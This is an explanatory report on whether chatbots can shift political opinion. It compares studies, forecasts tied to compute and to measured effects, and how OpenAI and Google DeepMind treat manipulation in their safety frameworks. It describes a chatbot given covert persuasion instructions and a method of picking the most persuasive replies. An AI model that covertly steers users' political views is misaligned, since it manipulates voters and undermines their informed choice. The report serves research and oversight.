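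A company determined to persuade people could make its chatbot argue harder than this one did, and could train the model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not do. But users rated even this restrained chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it. Other features of the trial made persuasion easier than usual, since few Americans have firm views on basic income. In one week of September 2026, about one conversation in 10,000 with Anthropic's Claude in the United States asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, someone with ten conversations a week would ask about once in 19 years, though the rate probably rises just before an election.

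### Whether model size predicts persuasion

If larger models were reliably more persuasive, a forecaster could predict persuasion from training compute and would have less need to measure it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 people in Britain and 19 language models that argued about 707 political issues. The models' estimated compute varied by a factor of more than 10,000.

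| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| ten times the compute | 1.6 |
| a hundred times the compute | 3.2 |
| a newer version of GPT-4o, with about the same compute | 3.5 |
| a second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| a prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain prompt to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| information about the person | 0.4 |

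Compute predicted persuasion among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, with a gain of 1.8 points for each tenfold increase. Among models that companies had refined by their own methods, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points, and the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and Grok-3 by 9.1, although Grok-3 had used an estimated 12 times as much compute. Scaling laws show the same pattern, working within a model family but doing much worse across families.

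The study shows that differences in later training can affect persuasiveness as much as a hundredfold increase in compute is predicted to. It doesn't show that compute stops mattering at the frontier, because the companies' models were few and their compute figures are estimates. The more recent *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found differences between companies. It compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people, and Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

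The reply-picking method raised a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o that had taken about 50 times as much compute. The 2025 study concludes that people with limited resources could build very persuasive systems. But the model that picked the replies was also a version of GPT-4o, so the full system was not small. A forecast about "a model with 8 billion parameters" would have left out the reply-picking model, which produced the improvement.

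Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself makes a model more persuasive. In the 2025 study, chats were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that interacting with people, or tailoring messages to them, was much more effective than sending a single generic message. If they are right, a campaign could get most of the persuasive effect without getting anyone to chat, so reaching enough people would be much less of an obstacle.

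### The forecast in both wordings

The property forecast below uses training compute because researchers have tested its link to persuasion more directly than that of any other model property. The forecast's threshold is about ten times Grok-3's estimated training compute. The numbers in both forecasts are illustrative.

| | By function | By model property |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | By the end of 2028, some chatbot can change its users' support for a ballot proposal by at least 5 percentage points in eight weeks. | By the end of 2028, a company will release a chatbot whose model took at least 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train. |
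| Bearer | any system, with any prompt and later training | one model |
| Conditions | at least 2,500 registered voters, who choose their own topics and can stop at any time | none |
| Resolution rule | A randomised trial compares everyone given the persuasive chatbot with everyone given an ordinary one, a week after the last conversation. The best estimate decides. | The developer's published figure decides. If there is none, Epoch AI's estimate does. |
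| If there is no evidence | void if nobody runs the trial | void if nobody publishes a figure |

The function forecast compares everyone given each chatbot, including people who never encounter the argument, so the result depends on how many people the argument reaches as well as how well it persuades them. Resolving the forecast also takes a large trial. The November trial had 2,566 people in its main comparison and a margin of error of about ±2.7 points. A trial of that size could distinguish a 5-point effect from zero, but not from a 3-point effect.

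Small changes to the functional wording would have reversed the verdict on the November trial. In the next table, every forecast about a change in support has a threshold of 5 points.

| What the forecast requires | What the trial found | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| a change in support right after one open conversation | 21 points | yes |
| the same change, a month later | not measured; about 8 points if it fades as in the 2025 study | unclear |
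| a change among everyone given the covert chatbot | 1 point | no |
| a change among those who received the covert argument | about 2 points | no |
| any statistically detectable effect of the covert chatbot | detectable on the three-question scale, but not on the $1,500 question | depends on the question |
| more votes per dollar than canvassing | no figures for cost per vote | unclear |
| a chatbot above a compute threshold | nothing relevant | unaffected |

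A forecaster who had written only "AI will be able to change voters' minds" could claim success from the first row, while a critic could claim failure from the third row of the same trial. Even the 1-point result doesn't show whether covert persuasion is dangerous, because an effect of that size could decide a close election. The estimate is also compatible with anything from a small shift in the opposite direction to a shift of almost 4 points.

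This argument would also apply to the property forecast if that forecast were about persuasion. In a separate experiment, Velez and colleagues tested the two models behind their chatbot. A single open conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. In everyday use with covert instructions, a mix of the same two models moved opinion by only 0.034. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the models' compute, architecture or pretraining loss, since these were the same in both settings.

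### How developers treat persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked in its original safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. The company said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not meet its criteria. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigate misuse.

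Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that persuasion is now not even a research category, the status OpenAI gave autonomous replication in the same revision. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. OpenAI's reason follows from its definition, but the definition is open to challenge. A manipulated election might cause no deaths or measurable financial damage, yet still give power to the wrong government for years. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework again.

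Persuasion has meanwhile reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets capability levels for the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

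Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The current version, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably cause severe harm as a result. Google also calls its level exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for the weights of such a model, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments with human participants that measure how well a model manipulates people and how readily it does so.

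Google's wording covers skill during conversations and, because it requires severe harm, also covers reach. But it doesn't set a numerical threshold for "substantially", so an evaluator could draw either conclusion from the November trial, depending on whether they looked at the open conversation or the covert chatbot.

The trial gives some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring, since no test before release can show how often people will bring up politics. But monitoring by the developer doesn't cover downloadable models that people run on their own machines, and it offers little protection if the developer is doing the persuading. For that case, Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders regularly give a chatbot the same prompts and check whether its answers have become more political.
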